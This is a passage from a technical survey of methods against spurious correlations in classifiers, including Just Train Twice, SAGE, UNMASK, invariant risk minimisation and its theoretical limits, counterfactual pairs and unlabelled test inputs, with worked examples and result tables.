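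Large language datasets raise the same difficulty. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) omits Just Train Twice from its CivilComments tests because the first model, the language network BERT, misclassified only about 3% of the examples, too few for the second stage to converge. Others have gotten reasonable results with the method on that dataset, so the cause was probably when and how the first model was trained rather than the data.

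Stopping the first network's training early doesn't help if the spurious correlation holds for every training image. If the 240 exceptions were removed from Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background could label every image correctly. Any errors the first network made would come from blur, odd poses or too little training, and giving those images extra weight wouldn't help the second network learn whether to use the bird or the background.

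Mislabelled examples are harder to detect, because they resemble minority examples that are hard to classify. Suppose 2% of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong. About 70 landbirds on land are then labelled "waterbird". A network that relies on the background will classify them as landbirds, so they enter the error set E along with about 55 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. More than half of the land images labelled "waterbird" in E are therefore landbirds, and each counts 19 times.

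Learning from Failure has the same weakness. It compares the late learning of exceptions to an earlier finding that networks learn randomly labelled examples late. The loss it uses for the biased network was first proposed for training on noisy labels, where the aim is to fit the clean examples and delay memorising the mislabelled ones. A high loss can therefore mean that an example is rare but correctly labelled, or that its label is wrong, and the loss alone can't distinguish the two. Background annotations would not fix this, since group labels normally combine the annotated background with the same faulty class label, so someone would have to check the bird images themselves.

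The effect of Just Train Twice depends heavily on the first model, as Ravuru and Srivastava's results on sentence pairs show. They trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, where the two sentences in each pair share most of their words but the second follows from the first in only half of the pairs. The method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 58.2% but lowered that of RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pretraining, from 74.5% to 72.5%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that RoBERTa's remaining errors reflect harder failures, and that giving these errors extra weight makes the failures worse.

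### Why no division of the data is right in general

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, in general, no search can find the right groups without at least one of these assumptions. From pooled data with no environment labels or other additional information, no method can reliably learn which features have a stable relation to the label.

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. Each has two environments of equal size, and the table gives how often each feature indicates the right label. Within each environment, the two features are independent given the label:

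| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, shape | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Case A, colour | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Case B, shape | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Case B, colour | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Shape is the stable feature in case A and colour in case B. When the environments are pooled, the two training sets have the same distribution, because shape and colour are both right for 64% of the images in each case and every other combination is as common in A as in B. An algorithm can divide the pooled data so that colour's reliability varies between environments or so that shape's does, and nothing in the data favours one division over the other. Puli and colleagues' theorem already ruled out a general method that works from inputs and labels alone. *ZIN* shows that inferring the missing environments from the same data does not get around this limit.

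Lin and colleagues' own method uses additional variables, such as the time or place at which each example was collected. Such a variable must carry no further information about the label once the core features are known. For every spurious feature, it must also be possible to use the variable to divide the data so that the feature's relation to the label differs between the parts. In case A, the date of each photograph would meet both conditions if the colour correlation weakened from one year to the next while shape stayed equally reliable. The developer has to judge whether the conditions hold, but timestamps, unlike group labels, are often free.

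In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) examine whether a method that looks for stable features across inferred groups will drop the spurious ones. They propose two criteria for judging this and show that existing methods can violate both.

The falsity exposure criterion requires the relation between the spurious features and the label to differ across groups, so that a classifier that relies on these features is visibly unstable. Groups based on a first model's errors may not meet this criterion if there are several spurious features. Suppose the background and a nearby object each match the class of a vehicle 95% of the time, independently given the class, and the first model uses only the background. Groups based on its errors separate matching from mismatched backgrounds, but the object still matches the class 95% of the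 time in both groups, so training on them does not penalize a classifier for using the object.

The label balance criterion requires each label to be equally common in every group. Otherwise even a core feature can look unstable. Suppose shape correctly indicates the label for 80% of the images with either label. If the labels are evenly split, an image whose shape indicates "1" has an 80% probability of having the label 1. In a group where 90% of the labels are 1, that probability is 97%.

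On CelebA, splitting the data by a model's errors can badly violate label balance. A model that used only gender would answer "dark" for every face, because most women in the dataset also have dark hair. Its errors would be all 24,267 blond faces, 94% of them women. One group would contain only blond faces and the other only dark-haired ones, so giving the errors extra weight would balance the classes without weakening the link between gender and blond hair. In practice, the first model also uses the hair, so its error set is less extreme, but some of Just Train Twice's gain on CelebA may come from this class balancing. To fix this, Chen and colleagues form groups with statistical independence tests and weight the examples so that the label proportions match.

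### Clustering the features of a finished network

Recent systems look for the groups in places other than a list of errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use the positions of examples in the feature space of an ERM network. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the average feature vector, or centre, of each class.
2. Split each class into examples closest to their own class's centre and examples closer to another's.
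3. Average the features within each part, then take the midpoint of the two averages as an estimate of where the class would lie without the spurious correlation.
4. Learn one scale and one shift for each feature so that all examples of a class move towards that midpoint.
5. Train a new classifier on the transformed features, with equal numbers from the two parts.

The method works if exceptions really do lie closer to the wrong class. Li and colleagues prove this for a simple model with two classes, in which the core feature has strength 1, the spurious feature has strength B, and the two agree in a share ρ of the examples. Their condition amounts to

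$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1$$

B has to exceed 1.05 if the features agree in 95% of examples, and 1.41 if they agree in 75%. Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that spurious features are simple, and present their own assumption as independent of the task. Their assumption is more precise, but it still requires the spurious feature to be the stronger one in the network. They acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker biases.

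These are their worst-group accuracies, next to figures they list for other methods:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Clustering | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

When Li and colleagues replaced the two parts of each class with random examples on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 74.0%, so the groups contribute to the method's performance. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for group DRO.

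The comparison has some problems, though. Li and colleagues list Just Train Twice as using no validation group labels, but the original paper uses them to tune it. They also fit the transformation on the validation set. On Waterbirds, this set has balanced backgrounds, so the method had data in which the correlation was already broken, even without group labels for the images. The lead of almost ten points over group DRO on CivilComments is also surprising for a method that uses less information, and an independent replication would be useful.

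### SAGE: generating the missing examples

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) removes the need for an existing validation set by generating one. It computes features for the training images with CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, and uses them to cluster the images within each class. It then adds a word for each cluster to the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and fine-tunes the generator on the training images with prompts that name the class and the cluster. The generator produces as many new training images as there are real ones, mostly from rare clusters, and a small validation set with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters. *SAGE* trains the final classifier with ERM on the real and generated training images, then corrects it by retraining its last layer on the generated validation set.

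This reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, compared with 73.2% and 44.6% for ERM. On MetaShift, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 79.1%. The training photographs in MetaShift show cats on beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bikes, and the test photographs show both animals with shelves. Most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from the generated validation set. With only the additional training images, worst-group accuracy is 77.5% on Waterbirds and 49.8% on CelebA.

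SAGE assumes that the clusters follow the spurious feature. If they followed pose or lighting instead, the method would balance those. Luo and colleagues checked the assumption afterwards with the true annotations. On average, 93.7% of the images in a Waterbirds cluster shared a background, and 98.2% of those in a CelebA cluster shared a gender. The corresponding figure on MetaShift was 72.5%. The CelebA figure is more impressive than the Waterbirds one because putting each class into a single cluster would give only 58% on CelebA, compared with 86% on Waterbirds, where the correlation is strong.

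The method needs no annotations of the spurious feature, and Luo and colleagues describe it as free of prior knowledge. But it relies on CLIP and Stable Diffusion, which both learned from huge collections of other images, and the generator must be able to draw a waterbird on land after seeing very few in the training set. A developer whose images, such as microscope slides, look nothing like those collections can't count on what these models have learned.

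The results also depend on how many validation images are generated per cluster word. With 8, 12 and 16 images, last-layer retraining of an ERM network gave worst-group accuracies of 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9% on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, with 2, 4 and 6 images, accuracies ranged from 62.6%, which is below ERM, to 73.4%. The threshold for merging similar clusters also differs between datasets, and Luo and colleagues give no rule for choosing either setting without group labels. On Waterbirds, SAGE's lead over the best earlier method without group labels is 0.8 points, much smaller than the 4.5-point spread from changing the number of images.

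### UNMASK: testing candidate patterns by intervention

The inferred groups in all these methods are anonymous, so a developer can't easily see which feature the method suppresses. UNMASK, a system for text classifiers, identifies its features explicitly. It uses GPT-4o, a large language model, to read batches of training examples without their labels and propose superficial patterns, each written as a line of Python that returns true or false. This produced 625 candidates for MultiNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava repaired faulty code, merged duplicates and kept only patterns whose association with a label also held on separate data, which left ten.

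A pattern that predicts the label in the data isn't necessarily one that the classifier uses. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite examples so that the pattern disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. A second language model checked the label, and the researchers measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. A person who reviewed 100 of the accepted rewrites found that 94 had kept their label. The table shows five of the ten patterns, with the average change in BERT's probability in percentage points:

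| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio in the data | Change after removal | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| An absolute word in each sentence, one of them negative | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
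| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

In all, the test confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong association in the data. That is true in principle, but the row is weak evidence for it, because the estimated effect is almost as large as for negation and missed statistical significance with only 27 rewritten examples, compared with 421 for negation.

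The confirmed patterns then define the groups. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Groups based on single words that predict toxicity, filtered by the same statistical tests, gave 68.2%. Six of the ten patterns contained words for the demographic identities that define the benchmark's groups. Together, they covered all eight identities except "male" and "female".

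Even once the patterns are found, results depend on the training method. On MultiNLI, the same last-layer retraining lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. The best result on HANS came from a different technique, which raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%. It trains a small model on only the listed patterns and the main model on what the small one can't capture, with extra weight on rare combinations of pattern and label. BERT still got most of the pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first wrong, although its accuracy on them rose from about 5% to about 37%.

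The intervention shows that a classifier depends on a pattern, but not whether that dependence is a mistake. The largest effect on CivilComments came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points, but insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. The 67 points are also an upper limit on the effect of the insults, because the rewrites usually removed several patterns at once. The researchers ran only the discovery stage on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers from language models. The strongest pattern it found in the safety questions was a refusal of a request about personal information, which the preferred answers were probably supposed to contain.

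UNMASK relies mainly on GPT-4o to determine which patterns are spurious, prompting it with a description of the task and a request for patterns that aren't essential to it. The model's output thus replaces an annotator's knowledge of the core feature. This is cheap (about $10 for a full run on MultiNLI), and a person can easily check the patterns because they are all readable. UNMASK can only find shortcuts that a short piece of code can express, which rules out topic and writing style, for example. It also builds its balanced groups from real training examples, so for each pattern it needs some examples that have the pattern but a different label.

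## What several training environments can reveal

Training data often comes from several known sources, such as hospitals, cameras or years. A developer who keeps these environments separate can see which correlations change between them, and this can partly replace test data. If a feature's relation to the label differs between the training hospitals, it may well differ again at a new one. Invariance methods therefore keep only the features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. The developer has to know which environment each example came from, but doesn't need group labels or test inputs.

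In Coloured MNIST, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both training environments, while colour does so 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. ERM relies on colour, and so would group DRO with the two environments as its groups, because colour is 80% to 90% reliable in every mixture of them and so predicts better than shape. An invariance method drops colour because its reliability differs between the environments. The resulting model also works when colour's reliability is far outside that range, as in the test environment, where it is 10%.

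Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a regression in which x₁ causes y and y causes x₂. The variable x₁ has variance σ², y is x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Their formulas give these best predictors of y:

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1.000 x₁ | 1.000 x₁ |
| x₂ only | 0.952 x₂ | 0.976 x₂ |
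| Both | 0.091 x₁ + 0.909 x₂ | 0.048 x₁ + 0.952 x₂ |

Only the regression on x₁ has the same coefficient in both environments. It is also the only one whose error stays bounded if a new environment can set x₂ to any value. The coefficients of the other regressions change by only a few hundredths, so a developer needs a lot of data to detect the change.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this comparison into a training objective. It splits a model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

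$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint means that refitting the classifier on any one environment, with Φ fixed, would not improve on w in that environment. A representation that contains only colour violates it, because the best classifier would give the label indicated by colour a probability of 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. A representation that contains only shape satisfies it, because the label indicated by shape would get a probability of 75% in both.

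Solving this exactly would require a separate optimisation for every environment at each step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here Φ outputs the prediction directly, and w is a single number fixed at 1. EIIL uses the same gradient, which measures how much rescaling the predictions would change the loss in one environment.

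Take a classifier that uses one feature and always gives probability c to the label it indicates. If the feature is right at rate r, the gradient under the usual logistic loss is s(c − r), where s = ln(c/(1 − c)). The penalty is therefore zero when the classifier's confidence equals its accuracy in every environment. These are the values for Coloured MNIST, summed over the two training environments:

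| | Confidence | Loss | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | 0.845 | 0.015 |
| Shape | 75% | 1.125 | 0 |

The classifier that uses colour has the lower total of the two until λ exceeds about 19. The developer has to set λ high enough for the small inconsistency between 80% and 90% to outweigh that classifier's lower loss.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test environment, where ERM scored 17.1%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that this advantage disappears when the developer selects settings by accuracy on the training environments.

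The penalty is also weaker than the original constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) reports a large gap between IRMv1 and the full objective, which can make IRMv1 do worse than ERM in new environments. It also reports that IRM is "extremely fragile to sampling". The formula s(c − r) implies another weakness. If a network confidently gives every training example its correct label, then r = 1 and c is close to 1 in every environment, so its penalty is almost zero. The network could do this by using the background for most images and memorising the exceptions.

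Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, found that whether IRM has an advantage over ERM depends on how the data was generated. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss one relevant difference, which is where the labels come from. When people label photographs by looking at them, the relation between the whole image and its label is often the same everywhere, so ERM has a good chance of finding it with enough varied data. When the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy that accompanies an X-ray, that relation is more likely to change between environments, and IRM can help more.

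### Spurious features that do not vary in training

Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training environments. A classifier that uses colour with 90% confidence now has no penalty and a lower loss than the shape classifier. Raising λ doesn't help, because colour is as stable as shape. The two environments have the same distribution, so the second only adds more examples. IRM would use colour, as ERM does, and be right 10% of the time in the usual test environment.

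Invariance methods therefore assume that every spurious correlation that will change in use also changes between the training environments. Suppose the digits also have thick or thin strokes, and stroke thickness agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so an invariance method would drop colour but keep thickness, then fail if the correlation between thickness and the label changed. Similarly, two hospitals may use different scanners but both X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. Comparing the hospitals could show that the scanner is a spurious feature, but not that the portable machine is one.

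The core feature's relationship with the label also has to be the same in every environment. If the people who label the second environment make more mistakes, shape might agree with the label 75% of the time in the first and 65% in the second. The criterion that rules out colour would then rule out shape too. In regression, Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise in the target to vary between environments, because this doesn't change the best prediction. But with binary labels, a different error rate changes the probability of each label for a given shape.

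A developer with one pooled dataset can't avoid the assumption by splitting the data. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random subsets follow the same distribution. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can produce different environments, but it may create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relation the developer wants to find. Methods that split the data by a model's errors need the assumptions about learning discussed earlier.

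### The number of environments

A single spurious feature is the easiest case. With several, an invariance method can find combinations that look stable even though each feature varies. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs to avoid this.

In their model, the label y is 1 or −1. The core features are normally distributed with mean yμ_c in every environment, and the spurious features are normally distributed with mean yμ_e, where μ_e depends on the environment. The input is a function of all these features, and the features can in principle be recovered from it. The researchers assume unlimited data from each environment, so none of the failures they find come from small samples.

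If the function is linear, they prove that the best predictor based on core features alone is the solution to the IRM objective if and only if

$$E>d_e$$

where E is the number of training environments and d_e the number of spurious features. The lower bound assumes that the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

An invented example with two spurious features, each with variance 1, shows why. The table gives their means in each environment:

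| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment 1 | 1.5y | 0.5y | 2y |
| Training environment 2 | 0.5y | 1.5y | 2y |
| Possible training environment 3 | 1.5y | 1.5y | 3y |
| Test environment | −0.5y | −1.5y | −2y |

Across the first two environments, each feature is unstable, but their sum has exactly the same relation to the label in both. The sign of the sum gives the right label 92% of the time in training and 8% of the time in the test environment. IRM does not penalize the sum, and including it lowers the loss. In the third environment, the sum averages 3y instead of 2y, which shows that it is unstable too. No other weighted sum of the two features is both informative and stable across all three environments.

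The loss of accuracy can be large. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when E ≤ d_e, a predictor that uses no core features can satisfy the IRM constraint. This predictor also makes fewer errors than the best predictor based on core features in every training environment where the spurious signal is strong enough. If the core features in the example allowed only 75% accuracy, the sum would be such a predictor.

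Photographs probably have far more properties that can correlate with a label than most datasets have environments. Coloured MNIST has two training environments and one added spurious feature, so by this count it has just enough environments. Success on Coloured MNIST is therefore weak evidence that IRM would work on photographs from three or four sources.

Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem assumes even more environments: more than d − r + d/r for inputs with d dimensions and a linear representation of rank r (one that keeps r independent combinations of the inputs). For images of 784 pixels and a representation of rank 10, that is more than 850. They describe the theorem as pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. But the theorem only gives a sufficient number, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM fails below the threshold in their model.

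### When the input is a non-linear function of the features

In the linear case, each new environment rules out some combinations of spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning fails when the representation can be non-linear. They construct a predictor that uses only the core features when the spurious features have values typical of a training environment, and otherwise makes the same predictions as ERM.

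This predictor looks almost perfectly invariant in training. With 100 spurious features, a suitable version differs from the best invariant predictor on at most about 4 training examples in a million, and its penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction. If the spurious features in a new environment are far enough from their training values, nearly every test example falls into the second part, and the predictor relies on spurious features as ERM does. If the correlations between those features and the label also reverse strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%, provided ERM's use of the spurious features worked reasonably well in every training environment.

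Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM doesn't fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting. ERM already does well when the test data resembles the training environments, and when the test data differs from them, the IRM objective no longer guarantees invariance. They extend the result to similar methods, including one that penalises differences in average loss between environments.

The theorem proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. The IRM network that scored 66.9% on the reversed colours was trained only on environments where colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time, so it did extrapolate. The objective alone can't explain this. Something about the network or its training must have favoured a rule that ignores colour everywhere over one that ignores it only on typical training images.

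### How different the environments are

Counting environments leaves out how much they differ. If colour is right 89% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, the difference is real, but a small sample won't reveal it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study how this affects the amount of data needed. In their model, the input has d dimensions, of which k carry the core features and d − k the spurious ones, but nobody knows in advance which directions are which. They measure the diversity of the environments by a separation parameter γ:

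$$\gamma=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{j}\Delta_j(X_{\text{core}})^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}$$

$$\Delta_j(x)=\max_e \mathbb{E}_e[X_{\text{sp},j}\mid X_{\text{core}}=x]-\min_e \mathbb{E}_e[X_{\text{sp},j}\mid X_{\text{core}}=x]$$

The gap Δ_j(x) is the difference between the highest and lowest environment averages of the spurious feature j, calculated over examples whose core features equal x. The parameter γ summarises the largest of these gaps over all values of x.

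Their main results are for a linear model in which the target Y depends on the core features plus noise, and the spurious features in environment e equal μ_e·Y plus noise. With their scaling, γ is the largest difference between two environments in any one component of μ_e. If μ_e is the same in all environments, γ is 0 and all the environments have the same distribution. Zhou and colleagues prove that in that case no amount of data can identify the core directions. The example with colour at 90% in both environments fails for the same reason.

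When γ is above 0, they find a critical number of examples per environment:

$$n^{*}=C\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where |𝓔| is the number of environments and C is a constant that depends on the noise and the shape of the data. The product k(d − k) is the number of values needed to specify k directions among d dimensions. With more than 2n\* examples per environment, some method can recover the core directions with an expected squared error proportional to k(d − k)/(n|𝓔|γ²). With fewer than n\*/2, every method has a substantial error on some distribution in the model.

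Halving γ therefore quadruples the data needed. Doubling the number of environments halves the number of examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. If everything else, including γ, is fixed, ten similar environments are no better than two with five times as many examples each.

This holds only under a further condition, because γ records the largest difference in a single feature and ignores the direction of the others. In the invented example with two spurious features, the first two environments differ by 1 in each feature, so γ = 1. Yet the sum of the features doesn't change at all. Zhou and colleagues check for such gaps with the matrix

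$$\mathcal{F}=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^{\top}$$

Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much the environments vary in the direction where they vary least. For the threshold to hold, this eigenvalue must be at least proportional to γ². In the example, the eigenvalue is 0 with two environments and 1 with three, and γ is 1 in both cases.

The matrix can cover all d − k spurious directions only if there are at least d − k + 1 environments. Since d − k is the number of spurious features, this is the same count that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for a different model. Here the condition is only sufficient, and Zhou and colleagues note that fewer environments may be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

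Zhou and colleagues conclude that the diversity of environments matters more than their number, and the lay summary of *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* advises developers to check diversity before they blame an algorithm. But the number still limits how many independent directions a set of environments can expose, so two hospitals can't reveal ten spurious features that change independently, even if the hospitals are very different.

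### Evidence on diversity

In simulations with known core features, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of these features that a method selected. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased this share from 20% to 100%. Random selection would achieve 20% in their standard set-up, where 4 of 20 features are core. Increasing the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%.

Their results on image datasets are harder to interpret. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

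| | ERM, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

Both methods do better with high diversity, but ERM improves about as much as IRM on Coloured MNIST and more on CelebA and Waterbirds. On those two datasets, "high diversity" means the researchers weakened the spurious correlation, which makes the task easier for any method. On Coloured MNIST, IRM leads ERM by 7 points even when γ is 0 and there are no differences between environments for it to use. Zhang and colleagues saw similar gains between identical environments and attributed them to early stopping and chance. The table therefore supports collecting more varied data, but it isn't good evidence that IRM uses the variation.

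Zhou and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no test data. The developer measures how strongly each learned feature correlates with the label in each environment, then takes the range of each feature's correlations across environments. The median range was 0.12 on Coloured MNIST with γ at 0 and 0.45 with high diversity. If the median is low, comparing these environments may reveal little. A high median is less informative, because the correlation for an important spurious feature may still have stayed constant while most of the others varied.

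### A possible limit on computation

Even with enough varied data, finding the core features might take too long. Zhou and colleagues prove a result of this kind under an unproven assumption. They assume that in some prediction problem, the label depends only on one hidden combination of a few of the many inputs. They also assume that enough data determines this combination, but that no algorithm can find it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

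They turn this into a problem with several environments (two are enough) by drawing new examples for each environment and adding one spurious feature, equal to μ_e times the label plus noise. An exhaustive search over directions can recover the hidden combination from a reasonable number of examples, but it takes exponential time. Any polynomial-time method that came close to the right direction would also solve the original problem, contradicting the assumption.

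The planted clique problem motivates the assumption. The task is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network, and researchers widely believe it is hard. Zhou and colleagues state that their assumption doesn't follow directly from known results about this problem. They also show that one simple candidate for the assumed problem can be easy. If each input's covariance with the label reveals its weight in the hidden combination, averaging the product of inputs and labels is enough to find the combination.

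The result is also a worst-case one about specially constructed problems, so it doesn't imply that typical datasets are hard. Zhou and colleagues list conditions under which efficient methods work, for example when simple correlations change between environments for the spurious features but not for the core ones. They think Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly meet this condition.

In addition, the difficulty comes entirely from the original prediction problem. The added spurious feature is easy to detect, and a developer who deleted it would still have to find the hidden combination. So the theorem shows that core features can be hard to find even when the data is sufficient to identify them, but it doesn't show that a spurious correlation makes them hard to find.

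### Pairs of examples as another source of information

When the environments are too few or too similar, a developer needs another kind of information. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, by Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, considers an unrecorded factor that influences both inputs and labels and becomes more or less common once the model is in use. Under the paper's assumptions, one additional recorded variable is enough to build a predictor for the new conditions without any test inputs.

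Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, use pairs of inputs that should receive the same prediction. A hospital could X-ray the same patient on two machines, or a developer could edit a photograph to put the same bird on a different background. Whatever differs within a pair is a feature the model should ignore. Their method, noisy counterfactual matching (NCM), works as follows for a linear classifier:

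1. Subtract one input of each pair from the other and collect the differences in a matrix.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the r directions that account for most of the differences.
3. Remove these directions from every training input.
4. Train the classifier on the result with ERM.

The second step matters because real pairs are imperfect. For instance, a patient may breathe differently in the second X-ray, so removing every difference exactly would also remove useful information.

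Each perfect pair can remove one spurious direction, so d_e pairs with linearly independent differences are enough to remove d_e spurious features. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, IRM needs more than d_e environments to do the same, and a pair is usually much easier to collect than a new environment. In a simulation with 100 dimensions, 20 of them spurious, NCM matched a classifier trained on the test distribution after using 20 perfect pairs. NCM still performed well with slightly noisy pairs, but its performance fell when the noise was large.

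For logistic regression, Bai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{test loss}\;\le\;\text{training loss}+\|\theta\|\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta^2+\lambda_{s+1}}$$

where θ is the vector of weights, λ₁ is the size of the test shift in the direction where it is largest, and δ is the error in the estimated spurious directions. The number s is r or the true number of spurious directions, whichever is smaller, and λ_{s+1} is the next largest shift after the first s. If r is too small, the classifier can still use some of the features that shift. If r is too large, the classifier loses core features and its training loss rises.

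The proof assumes that the test distribution differs only in features that neither cause the label nor influence its causes, though these features may change by any amount. The pairs also have to cover every such feature that will change, so pairs that differ only in background don't protect against a new camera. Developers can get suitable pairs by editing a feature they know is spurious, or by using two sources, such as two microscopes, that they know differ only in irrelevant ways. Bai and colleagues think the task is probably infeasible for someone with neither kind of knowledge.

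They tested NCM with a linear classifier on CLIP features and chose settings using data from the training distribution. They made pairs for Coloured MNIST by changing the colours, and built those for Waterbirds around the 240 training images that break the correlation. LISA, another method in the comparison, trains on blends of images that share a label or an environment.

| | Coloured MNIST, test accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
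|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.3% | 78.1% |
| IRM | 11.8% | 70.7% |
| LISA | 69.3% | 72.2% |
| NCM, random pairs | 17.6% | 26.9% |
| NCM, pairs of similar images | 64.9% | 52.1% |
| NCM, constructed pairs | 69.3% | 81.2% |

On Coloured MNIST, selecting with test data raised NCM's accuracy only to 71.4%. The developer supplies knowledge through the pairs, so NCM's result depends much less on the selection rule than IRM's does. LISA did equally well on this dataset without constructed pairs. On Waterbirds, NCM beat ERM by three points, but using pairs made at random or by matching similar images gave much worse results than ERM, because the birds in those pairs often differ as well as the backgrounds. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, matching similar images raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.3%, but random pairs lowered it to 65.3%.

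## What unlabelled test inputs can and cannot settle

When the training environments are too few or too similar, a developer may still have unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will be used. These inputs show which features occur together, and under the right assumption this is enough to work out how much the model should rely on the spurious feature.

### The agreement rate

In the coloured digits, shape indicates the right label at a rate p and colour at a rate r, independently given the label. The two indicate the same label when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on a share of inputs equal to

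$$a = pr+(1-p)(1-r)$$

A developer can measure this share without any labels. In training data with p = 0.75 and r = 0.9, it is 0.70. Suppose it is 0.30 in the test inputs. If the developer knows that p is still 0.75, the formula becomes a = 0.25 + 0.5r, which gives r = 0.10. The colour correlation has reversed, and a model that predicts the opposite of the label colour indicated in training will be right 90% of the time.

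If p may have changed too, many pairs of values fit. One is p = 0.10 and r = 0.75, which calls for very different answers:

| | p = 0.75, r = 0.10 | p = 0.10, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75% | 10% |
| Follow the opposite of shape | 25% | 90% |
| Follow colour | 10% | 75% |
| Follow the opposite of colour | 90% | 25% |

More inputs of the same kind would not help. If the two labels are equally common, each of the two combinations in which shape and colour agree makes up a/2 of the inputs, and each of the other two makes up (1 − a)/2. We can therefore learn nothing about p and r from unlabelled inputs beyond the value of a.

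Even a modest error about p can lead a developer to choose the worse model. Suppose shape has become slightly less reliable, with p = 0.65, and colour is still right 90% of the time. The agreement rate is then 0.62. A developer who assumes p = 0.75 will calculate r = 0.74, conclude that shape is slightly more reliable than colour, and choose a model that follows shape. That model will be right 65% of the time, while one that follows colour would be right 90% of the time.

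### Why no adaptation method works in general

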